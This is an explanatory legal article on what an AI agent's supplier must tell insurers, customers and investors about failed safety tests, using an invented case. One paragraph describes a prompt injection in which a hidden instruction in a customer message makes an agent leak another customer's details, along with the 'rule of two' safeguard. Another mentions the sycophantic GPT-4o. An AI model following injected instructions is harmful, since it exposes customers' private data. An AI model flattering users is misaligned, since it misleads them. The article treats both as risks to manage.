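A business need not tell its insurer what the insurer already knows, ought to know or is presumed to know, unless the insurer asks. An insurer knows what its underwriters on that risk know. It ought to know information it holds that those underwriters could readily access. It is presumed to know what an insurer offering that class of cover in that field would reasonably be expected to know. These rules could matter when a developer has published a system card, which describes how it tested a model and what risks it found.

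A specialist in AI insurance may therefore have to know the main findings in a leading model's card, though an underwriter of ordinary shop liability probably does not. Browne Jacobson's *How might AI impact fair presentation of risk in insurance?*, a law firm's article of July 2026, suggests that the standard could rise. If underwriting software routinely searched public sources, a court might treat insurers as knowing what a search would have found. Courts have not yet ruled on this, and a deployer can avoid the question by sending the insurer the card with the relevant pages marked. But the card describes the developer's model and does not cover errors that the supplier introduced when it built its own agent.

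A supplier can also disclose too much. If it sends 4,000 pages of logs, including a failure somewhere in them does not make the presentation fair. The requirement of clear and accessible disclosure is partly meant to prevent what the *Explanatory Notes* call "data dumps". Browne Jacobson suggest that courts may treat a large file as accessible once underwriters commonly use AI to read submissions, but relying on this before a court accepts it would be rash. A safer approach is to attach the logs to a short summary that gives the version, the source and number of the test conversations, the failures, the subjects left out and any later changes. According to the Notes, an overly brief or cryptic presentation is also unlikely to be enough.

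An insurer can also give up its right to information by asking a narrow question. In Clarendon Dental v Aviva, which Simmons & Simmons discuss, the insurer asked about insolvencies of the business and of "any partners, directors or family members involved in the business". The court read this as meaning only current partners and directors, so the insurer had waived disclosure about former ones. An underwriter who asks only whether the current version passed its tests may have waived disclosure of an earlier version's failure.

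### What an omission costs

An insurer that discovers an omission has no remedy unless it proves that, after a fair presentation, it would have refused the contract or agreed only to different terms. According to CMS, the insurer's underwriters in Berkshire gave evidence and produced a practice note from the time, under which staff should decline such a risk.

This could be a serious obstacle for insurers with silent cover. In Niramax v Zurich (2021), a waste company had not disclosed that an earlier insurer had imposed special terms. Davey explains that the new insurer priced such risks from the sum insured, the type of trade and the loss record, so the missing facts would not have affected its calculation. A junior underwriter had also put the business in the wrong category. The insurer argued that full disclosure would have sent the file to a senior colleague, who would have avoided the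 mistake and charged more. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the omission had to be an effective cause of the different terms. Davey notes that the 2015 Act is worded more loosely, and it may be enough that the terms would have differed but for the breach. Even on that test, an insurer that set the supplier's premium from turnover and trade alone would struggle to show that disclosure of a failed AI test would have changed the terms.

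If the insurer does prove its point, the remedy depends on what it would have done. Schedule 1 to the Act, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, contains the rules. Where the insurer would have charged a higher premium, it pays this share of the claim:

share paid = premium actually charged ÷ premium it would have charged

Suppose the supplier paid a premium of £120,000, and full disclosure would have raised it to £200,000. The supplier paid 60% of the higher premium, so the insurer pays 60% of the claim, which is £3 million on a claim otherwise worth £5 million. The supplier saved £80,000 in premium but lost £2 million of its claim. The table gives the result for other findings.

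| What the insurer proves | Payment on the £5 million claim | The £120,000 premium |
|---|---|---|
| It would have offered the same terms | £5 million | Insurer keeps it |
| It would have charged £200,000 | £3 million | Insurer keeps it |
| It would have charged £200,000 and made the supplier bear the first £500,000 | £2.7 million (60% of £4.5 million) | Insurer keeps it |
| It would have excluded medical advice, at the same premium | Nothing for losses from medical advice; the rest in full | Insurer keeps it |
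| It would have refused the risk | Nothing | Insurer returns it |
| It would have charged more or changed the terms, and the breach was deliberate or reckless | Nothing | Insurer keeps it |

Lawyers disagree about how to find the higher premium, and the courts have not settled the point. Davey would use the premium the parties would have agreed after negotiating, whereas Peter MacDonald Eggers, a leading practitioner, would use the premium the insurer would have wanted. If the insurer would have opened at £240,000 and the supplier would have bargained it down to £200,000, Davey's method gives a payout of £3 million and MacDonald Eggers's gives £2.5 million.

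A business can agree with its insurer in advance to avoid the reduction. Airmic, the British association for risk managers, has published a sample clause under which the insured pays the missing premium and keeps its full claim. In the example, the supplier would pay another £80,000 and receive £5 million.

A condition requiring a safeguard can be harsher on the insured business than a higher premium. In Delos, the trial judge thought the insurers would have insisted that the director resign, and that he would have done so. After deciding that there was no breach, the Court of Appeal commented that a court should read the missing condition into the policy. On that view, the insurers could have refused the claim because the director had not resigned, even though he would have done so if asked. An AI supplier could face the same difficulty. If a properly informed insurer would have required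 a filter for medical questions, and the agent ran without one, the supplier could not rely on its willingness to install it.

The last row of the table shows how much depends on the supplier's state of mind. A breach is deliberate if the insured knew it was breaking the duty, and reckless if it did not care whether it was. The *Explanatory Notes* describe recklessness as worse than carelessness. The insurer has to prove that the breach was deliberate or reckless. A finance director who forgot to ask the engineers for their results was probably careless. One who read about the medicine failures and deleted that paragraph from the submission would be in serious trouble, even if disclosure would have raised the premium by only a few thousand pounds.

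The Act defines what a company knows for the purposes of the duty to disclose, but it does not expressly apply that definition when asking whether a breach was deliberate. An insurer might therefore argue that the supplier acted deliberately because a middle manager hid the results, even though the board knew nothing.

### New facts during the policy

Suppose the supplier insured the agent for a year just before release, made a fair presentation, and then saw the failures in week two. English law imposes no general duty to tell the insurer. The duty of fair presentation applies before the contract is made, and the insurer has already charged a premium for the risk of losses during the year. If the insurer could renegotiate after each new problem, it could raise the premium or withdraw cover just when the policyholder needed it.

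Insurance contracts are still contracts of utmost good faith, but this does little to require a business to disclose later failures. Davey notes that in The Star Sea (2001) the House of Lords declined to extend the duty of disclosure to the claims stage. The *Insurance Act 2015* has since abolished an insurer's right to cancel the contract from the start for a breach of good faith.

Some events revive the duty to disclose or create a new one. If the insurer has not yet signed in week two, the supplier must disclose the failures and should correct its earlier statement. The Act allows corrections until the contract is made. Renewal also triggers the duty because the law treats it as a new contract. The supplier must then repeat its search and disclose what it has learned in production, rather than reuse last year's answers. In Berkshire, the director who handled the insurance renewed it without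 asking his colleagues whether anything had changed.

If the policy is changed midway through the year, which is called a variation, the duty to disclose returns, but only for changes in the risk that are relevant to the variation. A supplier that wants to add a new office to its policy probably need not mention the agent. If it asks to double the limit on claims about the agent's advice, the insurer would have a strong argument that the failures are relevant. If the supplier breaches this duty deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can treat the policy as ended from the date of the variation. For other breaches, the insurer can reduce claims that arise from events after the variation, using a premium calculation like the one above.

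Many policies also contain a change-of-risk clause, which English courts tend to read as covering only changes that take the risk outside what the parties had in mind. Turning off a safeguard can be such a change. In Ansari v New India Assurance (2009), the policy ceased to apply if the facts given to the insurer materially changed, and the Court of Appeal held that switching off the building's sprinkler system was a material change. A deployer that described its medicine filter to the insurer and later disabled it would be in a similar position.

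The supplier's own duty to notify is less clear. If the agent had been giving harmful answers in 0.4% of conversations since its first day, the supplier learned of the risk in week two, but the risk itself had not changed. The ordinary clause, which requires notice of a "material change in the risk", might not apply, whereas a clause that requires notice of any new information about the agent's safety would. If the failures began after an update to the underlying model, the ordinary clause is more likely to apply.

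### What the supplier must do in week two

The most urgent obligation usually comes from the policy's notification clause. Professional liability policies generally work on a claims-made basis, so a claim falls under the policy in force when someone makes it, even if the mistake happened earlier. They usually also cover later claims arising from circumstances the policyholder reported during the policy period. A supplier that reports the failures now can therefore secure cover under this year's policy for a claim that arrives in two years. If it stays silent until renewal, it has to disclose the failures to the new insurer, who may exclude them. Later claims might then have no cover under either policy.

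The wording of the clause determines how soon the duty arises. Some clauses require notice of circumstances that "may" give rise to a claim, while others require it only for circumstances "likely" to do so, which English courts have taken to mean at least a 50% chance. With steady traffic, the invented agent will have given about 3,700 harmful answers by the end of week two. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a claim, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one claim would be over 97%, and the supplier would struggle to argue that a claim was unlikely. It might still argue that the clause refers to a single event and that no single answer was likely to cause a claim, but it would risk losing its cover if that argument failed.

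The engineers need to tell whoever handles the supplier's insurance about the failures on the day they confirm them. That person has to check every policy that might cover the failures. Some policies make prompt notice a condition of payment, so the supplier should give notice without waiting to learn the cause. The notice should give the agent's version, the dates, the kinds of harmful answer, the deployers affected and any complaints so far. Liability policies also commonly forbid the insured to admit fault or settle without the insurer's consent, so the supplier should tell the insurer before offering anyone compensation.

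If the supplier knows the common cause of the failures, describing it can affect how much the insurer pays. Trout and colleagues note that policies often bundle related losses into one, and that the usual tests of time and place fit AI failures badly. Suppose the 8,000 harmful answers cost customers £500 each, the supplier has to compensate them all, and it must bear the first £10,000 of every claim under its policy. The insurer would pay £3.99 million if the losses counted as a single claim, but nothing if they counted as separate claims, because each would be below £10,000.

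### The application form in the United States

In American law, the duty to disclose depends more on what the insurer asks. The rules vary by state, but outside marine insurance a business generally does not have to volunteer facts the insurer did not ask about, as long as it does not conceal them fraudulently. California is stricter, since its insurance code requires each side to disclose material facts that it knows and the other cannot find out. In Illinois, which is closer to the usual approach, an insurer can rely on a false statement only if it appears in the policy or the written application and either the applicant meant to deceive or the statement materially affected the risk.

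An insurer that believes an applicant gave a wrong answer may ask a court to rescind the policy, that is, to treat it as if it had never existed. Travelers did this in Travelers v International Control Services (2022), in a federal court in Illinois. The company, an electronics manufacturer, had stated when applying for cyber insurance that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the company used it to protect its firewall but not the server that the attackers had reached. The company agreed to rescission within about two months, so no judge ruled on the arguments and the case set no precedent.

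An AI supplier could make the same kind of mistake as the manufacturer. If the form asked whether it tests "all customer-facing AI systems" before release, it might answer yes although it had tested the model but not the finished agent. That answer would be partly true. Rescission would leave the supplier with no cover, whereas an English court might just reduce the claim if the insurer would still have offered cover at a higher premium.

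In most states, the American supplier could stay silent about its failed medicine test if the form did not ask about AI, but the English supplier would have to disclose it. The difference is smaller when an English insurer uses a detailed form, because an insurer that asks narrow questions may waive its right to wider disclosure. American forms also often require applicants to correct any answers that change before cover starts, so the American supplier may have to report failures it discovers in that interval.

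### What AI underwriters ask for

Insurers are still working out what to ask about AI agents. Trout and colleagues recommend questions that most underwriters may not ask today. They say underwriters should request test logs from before deployment, incident logs from afterwards, incident response plans and procedures for reporting near misses. Underwriters should also find out whether the agent acts or only makes recommendations, how often human staff override it, and whether the supplier can return to an earlier version. Trout and colleagues think some of the most useful information concerns the person in charge of AI risk, including whether that person can explain the agent's main safeguards.

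One safeguard they mention is the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing input from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making significant changes. A customer-service agent that reads strangers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds has all three. An attacker could hide an instruction in a message to make the agent send out another customer's details, so the agent's supplier should expect questions from its insurer.

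Trout and colleagues are sceptical of questionnaires on their own, because applicants often answer them wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and the answers describe a single moment in the year. If the invented supplier had filled one in just before release, its insurer's records would have shown no failures throughout the next twelve months. They would add performance evaluations, which estimate how often the system fails in the conditions it will actually meet, and red teaming, in which testers attack the system to see how badly it can fail. The estimated frequency and severity would help to set the premium. They argue that these tests need to be repeated regularly because models and attacks change from month to month, and note that some standards already require technical evaluations every quarter.

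These habits could change both what insurers learn and how the law treats nondisclosure. Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, a circumstance may be material if people in that class of insurance and field of activity generally understand that a fair presentation should cover it. Once most AI underwriters expect incident logs, a supplier will find it hard to argue that it did not know they mattered. An insurer that uses test results to set its prices will also find it easier to prove that an undisclosed failure would have raised the premium.

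An insurer can also make quarterly testing a warranty, which is a promise that the supplier must keep exactly. The *Insurance Act 2015* forbids a general clause that turns every answer on the application form into a warranty, but the insurer can write a specific one. If the supplier then skips a quarterly test, the insurer need not pay for losses that occur before the supplier corrects the breach, unless the supplier shows that skipping the test could not have increased the risk of the loss that actually occurred. The supplier would find this difficult to show if a customer acted on a wrong answer about medicines and the missed test would have included questions about medicines.

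## What a supplier may say to customers about its tests

The duty of fair presentation protects insurers, but a business that buys an AI agent has no equivalent protection. In an ordinary commercial negotiation, English law lets a supplier keep quiet about facts that would deter the customer, even if it knows the customer has overlooked them. It could sell an untested agent, provided it said nothing about testing. If the agent then proved unfit for its job, the supplier might be liable for that, but not for failing to disclose that the agent was untested.

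The usual justification for not requiring disclosure is that each side can protect itself. A customer can ask questions, run a trial, insist on a written promise or offer a lower price. These protections work less well for a buyer of AI than for a buyer of office chairs, because only the supplier sees its test logs. Carter v Boehm, an insurance case, involved a similar imbalance, since only the governor knew how weak his fort was. English courts have still not extended the insurance duty of disclosure to software contracts, and American law is broadly similar. French law is stricter. Since 2016, the Civil Code has required each party to disclose information that it knows would be decisive for the other, if the other is legitimately unaware of it.

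An English supplier starts to lose the protection of silence when it talks about its tests.

| What the supplier does | Example | Usual legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a false statement | It claims 3,000 test conversations but ran 300 | A customer who relied on the claim can seek damages and sometimes cancel the contract |
| Tells a half-truth | It reports a clean final test but leaves out five failed ones on the same version | The same as for a false statement |
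| Gives an opinion without a reasonable basis | It believes the agent is safe for pharmacies, but nobody has checked | The same, if the customer could take the opinion to rest on some enquiry |
| Gives a contractual warranty | It promises at most one harmful answer per 1,000 conversations | Damages if the agent does worse, even if nobody was at fault |
| Stays silent | It never mentions testing | Generally none |

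A false statement of fact that persuades someone to enter a contract is a misrepresentation. It is fraudulent if the speaker knew it was false or did not care whether it was true. Even without fraud, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 gives the customer damages unless the supplier proves that it reasonably believed the statement up to the time of the contract. Putting the burden of proof on the supplier helps a customer who has never seen the test logs.

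A warranty in a supply contract is a promise that something is true or will happen. Suppose a retailer pays £100,000 for an agent that is worth £20,000 to it but would have been worth £150,000 if it had worked as described. Damages for misrepresentation put the retailer where it would have been if it had never signed, so it recovers £80,000. Damages for breach of warranty give it the value it was promised, so it recovers £130,000. But if the supplier promised only that the agent had passed a particular test, and it had, the supplier has kept its promise, however badly the agent performs later.

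### What "passed safety testing" implies

The invented supplier's claim was literally true. A customer who feels misled therefore has to show that the words implied something false. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A supplier that claims a test result implies that it carried out a proper analysis.
2. It implies that the test bears on the customer's intended use.
3. It implies that it knows of no result that contradicts the claim.
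4. If any of these implied statements is false and the customer relied on it, the supplier has made a misrepresentation even though its words were true.

### Whether the supplier did a proper analysis

English courts have enforced the first premise against a technology supplier. In 2000, the broadcaster Sky chose the IT company EDS to build a customer-service system for about £48 million. EDS had said the system could go live in nine months. Sky contended that the full system was ready only in March 2006 and cost about £265 million, according to *BSkyB v EDS* (2010), a note by two barristers for the Society for Computers and Law.

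The judge accepted that by giving a timetable, EDS had also represented that it had properly analysed the time needed and had reasonable grounds for its opinion. But nobody had established what work the launch required, put it into a credible order or calculated how many people it would take. The managing director in charge of the bid had offered the date that Sky wanted. The judge found that he had acted dishonestly. *BSkyB v EDS*, a note by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains that recklessness about the truth was enough for fraud. A sales director who writes "passed safety testing" without asking whether anybody ran a test would be taking the same risk.

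EDS's cost estimate was also too low, by a factor of about five on Sky's figures. Sky still lost that part of the case, because the judge looked at how EDS had made its estimates rather than how accurate they were. Mulley, in *BSkyB v EDS*, reports that the judge thought EDS had estimated the cost properly and had reasonable grounds for believing it could keep to the budget.

The same approach would protect a supplier whose agent passed partly by luck. If the supplier designed the test sensibly and reported it honestly, later failures do not show that it misled anyone. A supplier that counted reworded copies of the same scenarios as separate tests would be in more trouble, because it would have claimed far more evidence than it had.

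There is less agreement on how to analyse an AI agent properly than on how to plan an IT project. EDS's experts could discuss recognised stages of estimating, whereas AI suppliers disagree about how many conversations to test and where to get them. The judge in BSkyB did not demand more certainty than was possible at the start of a large project. A court would probably give an AI supplier similar leeway, but would not excuse a supplier that had done no analysis.

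An AI supplier that tells customers it has "fixed and retested" its agent is making a new claim and needs new evidence for it. EDS later told Sky that it had replanned the work and now had an achievable plan. SCL's *Don't Oversell* describes this statement as the negligent misrepresentation in the case, because the new plan was not based on proper analysis either.

EDS's contract limited damages to £30 million, but the limit did not apply to fraud. A clause stating that the written contract was the entire agreement did not protect EDS from liability for what it had said beforehand. The parties settled for £318 million, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Case Comment BSkyB Ltd & Anor v HP Enterprise Services UK Ltd* (2010).

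### Whether the test bears on the customer's use

The second premise is weaker because it depends on what the supplier knew about the customer. If the supplier writes "passed safety testing" in a bid to a pharmacy chain, the chain can reasonably assume that the tests included questions about medicines. If the supplier writes the same words on a public website, a pharmacy that bought the agent online without revealing its business would struggle to claim that the supplier had promised anything about medicines.

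In many sales, the supplier knows only part of how the customer will use the system. It may know that a customer sells cosmetics without knowing that people will ask the customer's AI agent about allergies. Vandercruyssen and Savill (2026), in *AI-related litigation set to get messier*, expect English courts to look beyond headline scores and ask whether the supplier treated a general benchmark as evidence about a specific task without justifying it, and whether it tested with real users and data. This is an informed prediction by two lawyers at Hogan Lovells, not yet case law.

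The more detailed a supplier's claim, the more it implies that the supplier has checked. "We tested this agent for use in pharmacies" gives a customer much better grounds for complaint than "we take safety seriously", which is too vague to prove true or false.

### Whether a known result contradicts the claim

In Smith v Land and House Property Corp (1884), the sellers of a hotel described its tenant as "most desirable" although he was behind with the rent. The Court of Appeal held that when one side knows the facts better than the other, its opinion implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion.

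Justice Kagan quoted that case in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing-home residents and had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. After the federal government sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers, pension funds that had bought its shares argued that the statement was false or misleading.

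The court held that an honest opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about what it did to form the opinion, or what it knew at the time, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, a company that calls its conduct lawful may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer or if its lawyers told it the opposite. The court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether Omnicare had misled anyone under this test.

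Companies do not have to mention every doubt. In the court's example, one junior lawyer thinks a practice is illegal, but six senior colleagues approve it. The company could leave out the junior lawyer's view without making its opinion misleading, even if that lawyer proved right. The doubts of a few OpenAI testers about the sycophantic GPT-4o are closer to this example than to a clear warning from a company's lawyers.

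The effect of a failed test depends on what the supplier did next. The early version, for example, gave dangerous answers to 9 of 300 questions about medicines. If the supplier repaired the agent and a proper retest was clean, the first result does not contradict a claim that the new version passed. The supplier must still tell an insurer about the first result, but a customer generally has to ask. If the supplier changed nothing and reran the test until it got a clean result, the early failures directly contradict the claim.

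A pass can be almost worthless as evidence if the supplier ran the test many times. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a harmful answer. A supplier that ran the test 20 times, each time with new conversations, would have about a 64% chance of at least one clean run. If it reported only that run, its claim could be literally true, but a customer would reasonably think the agent had passed on the first attempt or close to it.

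A supplier can mislead customers by saying it is "not aware of any harmful answers" when nobody has opened the logs. Notts Patent Brick v Butler (1886) involved a similar statement. A seller's solicitor told the buyer that he was not aware of any restrictions on the use of some land, which was true only because he had not read the deeds. The court let the buyer withdraw from the purchase.

### The reply that everyone knows AI is unreliable

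Suppliers can object, with some justification, that no sensible customer takes "passed safety testing" as a guarantee. Chatbots carry notices that they can make mistakes, and most people who use them have seen one. In Omnicare, the court expected readers to consider caveats and industry customs, so a customer that discovers one wrong answer after signing cannot show from that alone that the supplier misled it.

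But the objection only rebuts a claim that the agent would never fail, and the three premises do not depend on that claim. A customer can know that AI makes mistakes without knowing that the supplier tested the wrong subject or hid 19 failed runs. That knowledge may even lead the customer to rely more on the test result, because the result is the main evidence that this agent is better than most.

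Hogan Lovells warns that a general disclaimer may not help much either if the supplier has also made a specific claim about performance. In England, a clause that excludes liability for misrepresentation is valid only if it is reasonable, and no clause protects a supplier from its own fraud. The supplier also gains little by arguing that the customer could have checked the claim. In Redgrave v Hurd (1881), the Court of Appeal let the buyer of a solicitor's practice out of the contract even though he had not properly examined papers, available to him, that would have shown its true income.

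### What the supplier may tell investors

Omnicare concerned investors, so it applies to customers only by analogy. The statute in that case, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, covers the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. Buyers of the shares do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, so the rule is stricter than ordinary fraud law.

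Suppose the invented supplier goes public and writes, "We believe our agents are safe for our customers to use." If pharmacies provided a third of its revenue and it had tested no questions about medicines, an investor could argue that not disclosing this made the opinion misleading. Writing "We believe our agents are safe because they passed testing on medical questions" would be worse, because the claim about testing is a false statement of fact, even if the supplier sincerely believes its agents are safe.

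Courts applying Section 11 assess the registration statement as it stood when it took effect. Failures that engineers discover two weeks later do not make it false, though they may show that the testing behind it was poor. Rule 10b-5, the main American rule on securities fraud, covers later statements such as a quarterly presentation. In Macquarie v Moab (2024), the Supreme Court held that a half-truth can breach the rule's provision on misleading statements, but pure silence cannot. The supplier might therefore lawfully leave the agent out of its next presentation, at least under that rule, but it could not safely boast about the agent's clean test without disclosing the 8,000 harmful answers.

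### Enforcement cases

Most disputes about AI test claims so far have involved regulators and ended in settlements, so courts have ruled on few of the allegations. The best case for comparing a claimed figure with a measured one involves Workado, an Arizona company that advertised its software as 98.3% accurate at detecting whether AI had written a text.

The Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, a complaint issued in August 2025, traces Workado's accuracy figure to tests that students in Norway ran on academic text. The students had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mainly submitted marketing copy, and the company ran no tests on that.

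The students had also published results for non-academic writing. On a mixture of human and AI texts, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, but it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The figures differ because accuracy also counts the human texts that the model classified correctly. If both came from one test with equal amounts of each kind of text, the model got about 96% of the human texts right, and most of its errors were on the AI-written texts that customers were paying it to detect. The commission's own press release confused the two measures by describing 53% as the accuracy rate.

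Workado's claim conflicted with all three premises. The company had done no analysis for its customers' use, its evidence came from a different kind of text, and published results contradicted the claim. A supplier would make a similar mistake if it advertised its agent using the developer's tests of the underlying model.

The Federal Trade Commission voted 3–0 to approve a final order that bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. According to the commission's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis of the order as first proposed, the evidence must also be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, and Workado must describe it on its website within a day of making a claim. How much evidence is sufficient remains unclear. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025),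 Crowell & Moring expects sufficient evidence to include information about how the seller trained and tested the model.

The Texas case against Pieces Technologies is harder to assess because the company's advertised error rates are available but the figures to compare them with are not. Pieces sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Healthcare Dive reports that it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. The two limits are the same number, so a hospital would need definitions of "critical" and "severe" to know what either meant.

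The Texas attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate", but the accounts of the settlement give no measured rate for comparison. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. By the rule of three, Pieces would have had to find no severe hallucinations in about 300,000 independent summaries to support its claim of a rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

Under its 2024 settlement with the Texas attorney general, Pieces must disclose what its metrics mean and how it calculated them, or hire an independent auditor to support its claims, according to Fox in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that the agreement also bars unsupported claims about accuracy and testing. It lasts five years, although Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could end it after one. According to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus.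 and Com. Code Section 17.58*, breaking such an agreement counts as initial evidence that the company has broken the state's consumer law, and individual customers can still sue.

The cases from 2026 offer no similar comparison. In March, the Federal Trade Commission settled with Air AI, which it had accused of misrepresenting its products' performance, but much of the case concerned promises about earnings and refunds. In May, it settled with Cox Media Group. *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims* (Gordon and Lawrence, 2026) describes the main question in that case as whether the company's advertising service used people's conversations at all.

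The commission has also become more selective about AI. In December 2025, it set aside an order against the writing tool Rytr that had rested partly on the theory that users could generate fake reviews with the tool. Neither of the two grounds in the original complaint was a false claim about test results (Holland & Knight, 2026). In July 2026, the commission proposed a policy statement on developers that alter a model's outputs to satisfy state laws. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the proposal with earlier cases on overstated capabilities. Neither step makes it safer to advertise an accuracy figure without evidence.

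### Failures discovered before the customer signs

A statement that was true when the supplier made it can become misleading before the customer signs. In With v O'Flanagan (1936), a doctor selling his practice told the buyers that it brought in £2,000 a year. By the time they signed four months later, he had been ill and most of his patients had left. The Court of Appeal held that he should have told the buyers about the change, and it allowed them to cancel the purchase.

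Suppose two retailers receive the supplier's brochure before launch. One signs immediately, and the other signs in week three, after the engineers have noticed the failures. The supplier had nothing to correct when the first retailer signed, but it needs to correct its claim before the second one does.

The supplier might reply that the doctor's figure had become false, whereas it is still true that its agent passed the test. The second retailer's answer relies on the third premise. Until the contract is made, the claim still implies that the supplier knows of nothing that contradicts it, and a failure rate of one in 250 contradicts any reasonable reading of "passed safety testing". Similarly, American law generally requires someone who learns that an earlier statement has become misleading to correct it before the other side acts on it.

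A supplier has no defence just because its sales team did not know what its engineers knew. The customer might fail to prove fraud, since in BSkyB the judge found only one of EDS's employees dishonest. But under the Misrepresentation Act the supplier would have to prove that it reasonably believed its claim up to the time the contract was made. That would be difficult if its own system held a week-old ticket about harmful answers.

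The correction has to reach the person who is about to rely on the claim, so quietly editing the website is not enough. While the engineers are still checking the count, the sales team can postpone signing or tell the customer what the engineers have seen and what they have not yet confirmed.

The law of misrepresentation gives the first retailer little protection after signing. Unless the failures are dangerous enough to require a warning, the contract largely determines what the supplier must tell the retailer.

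### Contract terms on tests and failures

A customer can use the contract to get information that the general law lets the supplier withhold. The simplest term to write requires the supplier to disclose its test conditions. The supplier attaches a record of the version and settings it tested, the source and number of conversations, the grader's instructions, the threshold, the subjects it left out and any failed runs. It also promises to update the record when it changes the agent. The record may overlap with the instructions for use that some statutes require, but a contract can require much more detail.

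An audit right lets a customer, such as a retailer, check the supplier's record. The supplier will usually resist giving full access to its logs, because they contain information about other businesses' customers. The supplier may instead agree to let the retailer run its own questions through the agent, or to let an independent auditor read the logs and report the totals. The retailer should use its audit right, since its insurer can hold an unused one against it.

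A clause on incident notice needs a clear trigger. If the trigger is "significant safety issues", the parties could disagree about whether 20 wrong answers are significant. They could instead agree that people will grade a random sample of 5,000 conversations each month, and that the supplier must notify the retailer within two working days if 12 or more contain a harmful answer. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% would reach that threshold by chance in about one month in 180. The invented agent, with a rate of 0.4%, would reach it in about 98% of months. A single answer that puts someone in danger should trigger notice whatever the total.

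The supplier and the retailer need to notify each other, since the retailer hears the complaints and knows if somebody has switched off a filter. The supplier also needs the developer to promise to tell it when the underlying model changes, or it may be unable to keep its own promise to the retailer. The supplier and the retailer should agree that giving notice does not admit fault, because their liability insurance may forbid admissions.

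### A replacement for "passed safety testing"

If the invented supplier wrote its own test conversations, ran them once and covered only shopping questions, it could tell customers:

> In March, version 2.1 of our agent gave no harmful answers in 3,000 independent test conversations. Our staff wrote the conversations, which were about orders, refunds and deliveries. The true failure rate in similar conversations could still be about one in 1,000, and we have not tested questions about medicines.

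The version number prevents a customer from assuming that the result covers later updates. The supplier mentions that staff wrote the conversations because real customers may ask different questions. It may use the word "independent" only if it is accurate. If staff reworded 100 scenarios to reach 3,000, the supplier should disclose that and give the higher bound of about three in 100. The supplier also needs to explain in the attached test record what its grader counted as harmful.

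By the end of week two, even this sentence would mislead customers unless the supplier added that the agent has given harmful answers in about one of every 250 real conversations since its release, and that the supplier does not yet know why.

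## The duty to warn once failures are known

The retailer that signed before launch has no claim for misrepresentation, because the supplier's statements were accurate at the time, but it may still have a right to a warning. In much of the United States, a supplier that learns of a danger after the sale must warn the people at risk if a reasonable business would do so, even if the contract does not mention warnings.

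The best-known statement of this post-sale duty is section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published it in 1998, and state courts can choose whether to follow it. Under section 10, a reasonable seller would give a warning when four conditions hold:

1. The seller knows, or ought to know, of a serious danger that the product will injure someone or damage property.
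2. The seller can identify the people who need a warning and can reasonably assume that they do not know about the risk.
3. The seller can get the warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire applied these conditions in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012). Roderick Jenks fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack in 2006 and was seriously injured. The manufacturer, Textron, had mentioned the danger of riding there only on a dashboard sticker. Three years earlier, the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. A company lawyer asked for more details but apparently told nobody else at Textron.

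The judge cited more than a dozen decisions from other courts in predicting that New Hampshire's highest court would accept section 10, and he allowed the claimants to present their evidence at trial. He did not decide whether Textron had broken the duty to warn.

English courts reach a similar result through the law of negligence. In Walton v British Leyland (1978), a carmaker knew wheels were coming off one of its models and told its dealers, but not the owners. The judge held the company liable to a family injured when their car lost a wheel. An AI supplier that warned its deployers about a danger, and knew they were not passing the warning on, could face the same criticism.

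### Warning, repair, withdrawal and recall

A warning tells people about the danger without changing the product. Other responses change or remove the product, and each leaves somebody at risk.

| Response | What the supplier does with its agent | Who is still at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells deployers and users which answers are unreliable | Anyone who misses or ignores the message |
| Repair | Changes the agent so that it stops giving those answers | People who have already had a wrong answer |
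| Withdrawal | Stops supplying the agent to new deployers | Existing deployers and their customers |
| Recall | Switches the agent off for existing deployers too | People who have already had a wrong answer |

American law imposes a narrower duty to recall than to warn. Under section 11 of the same Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. In Walton, by contrast, the judge thought British Leyland should have recalled the cars.

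A carmaker can send owners a warning letter for much less than a recall costs. For an AI supplier, warning customers may be harder than fixing the agent. The supplier can block all questions about medicines in minutes, but it may need weeks to find everyone who has already had a wrong answer. Fixing the agent does not help a customer who has already written down the wrong dose.

### The four conditions in week two

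Suppose the supplier's staff read 200 of the harmful answers and find that 10 concern medicines and the rest concern refunds and deliveries. If the sample is representative, the agent gives about 400 harmful answers about medicines a month, or 13 a day, and has given about 185 by the end of week two.

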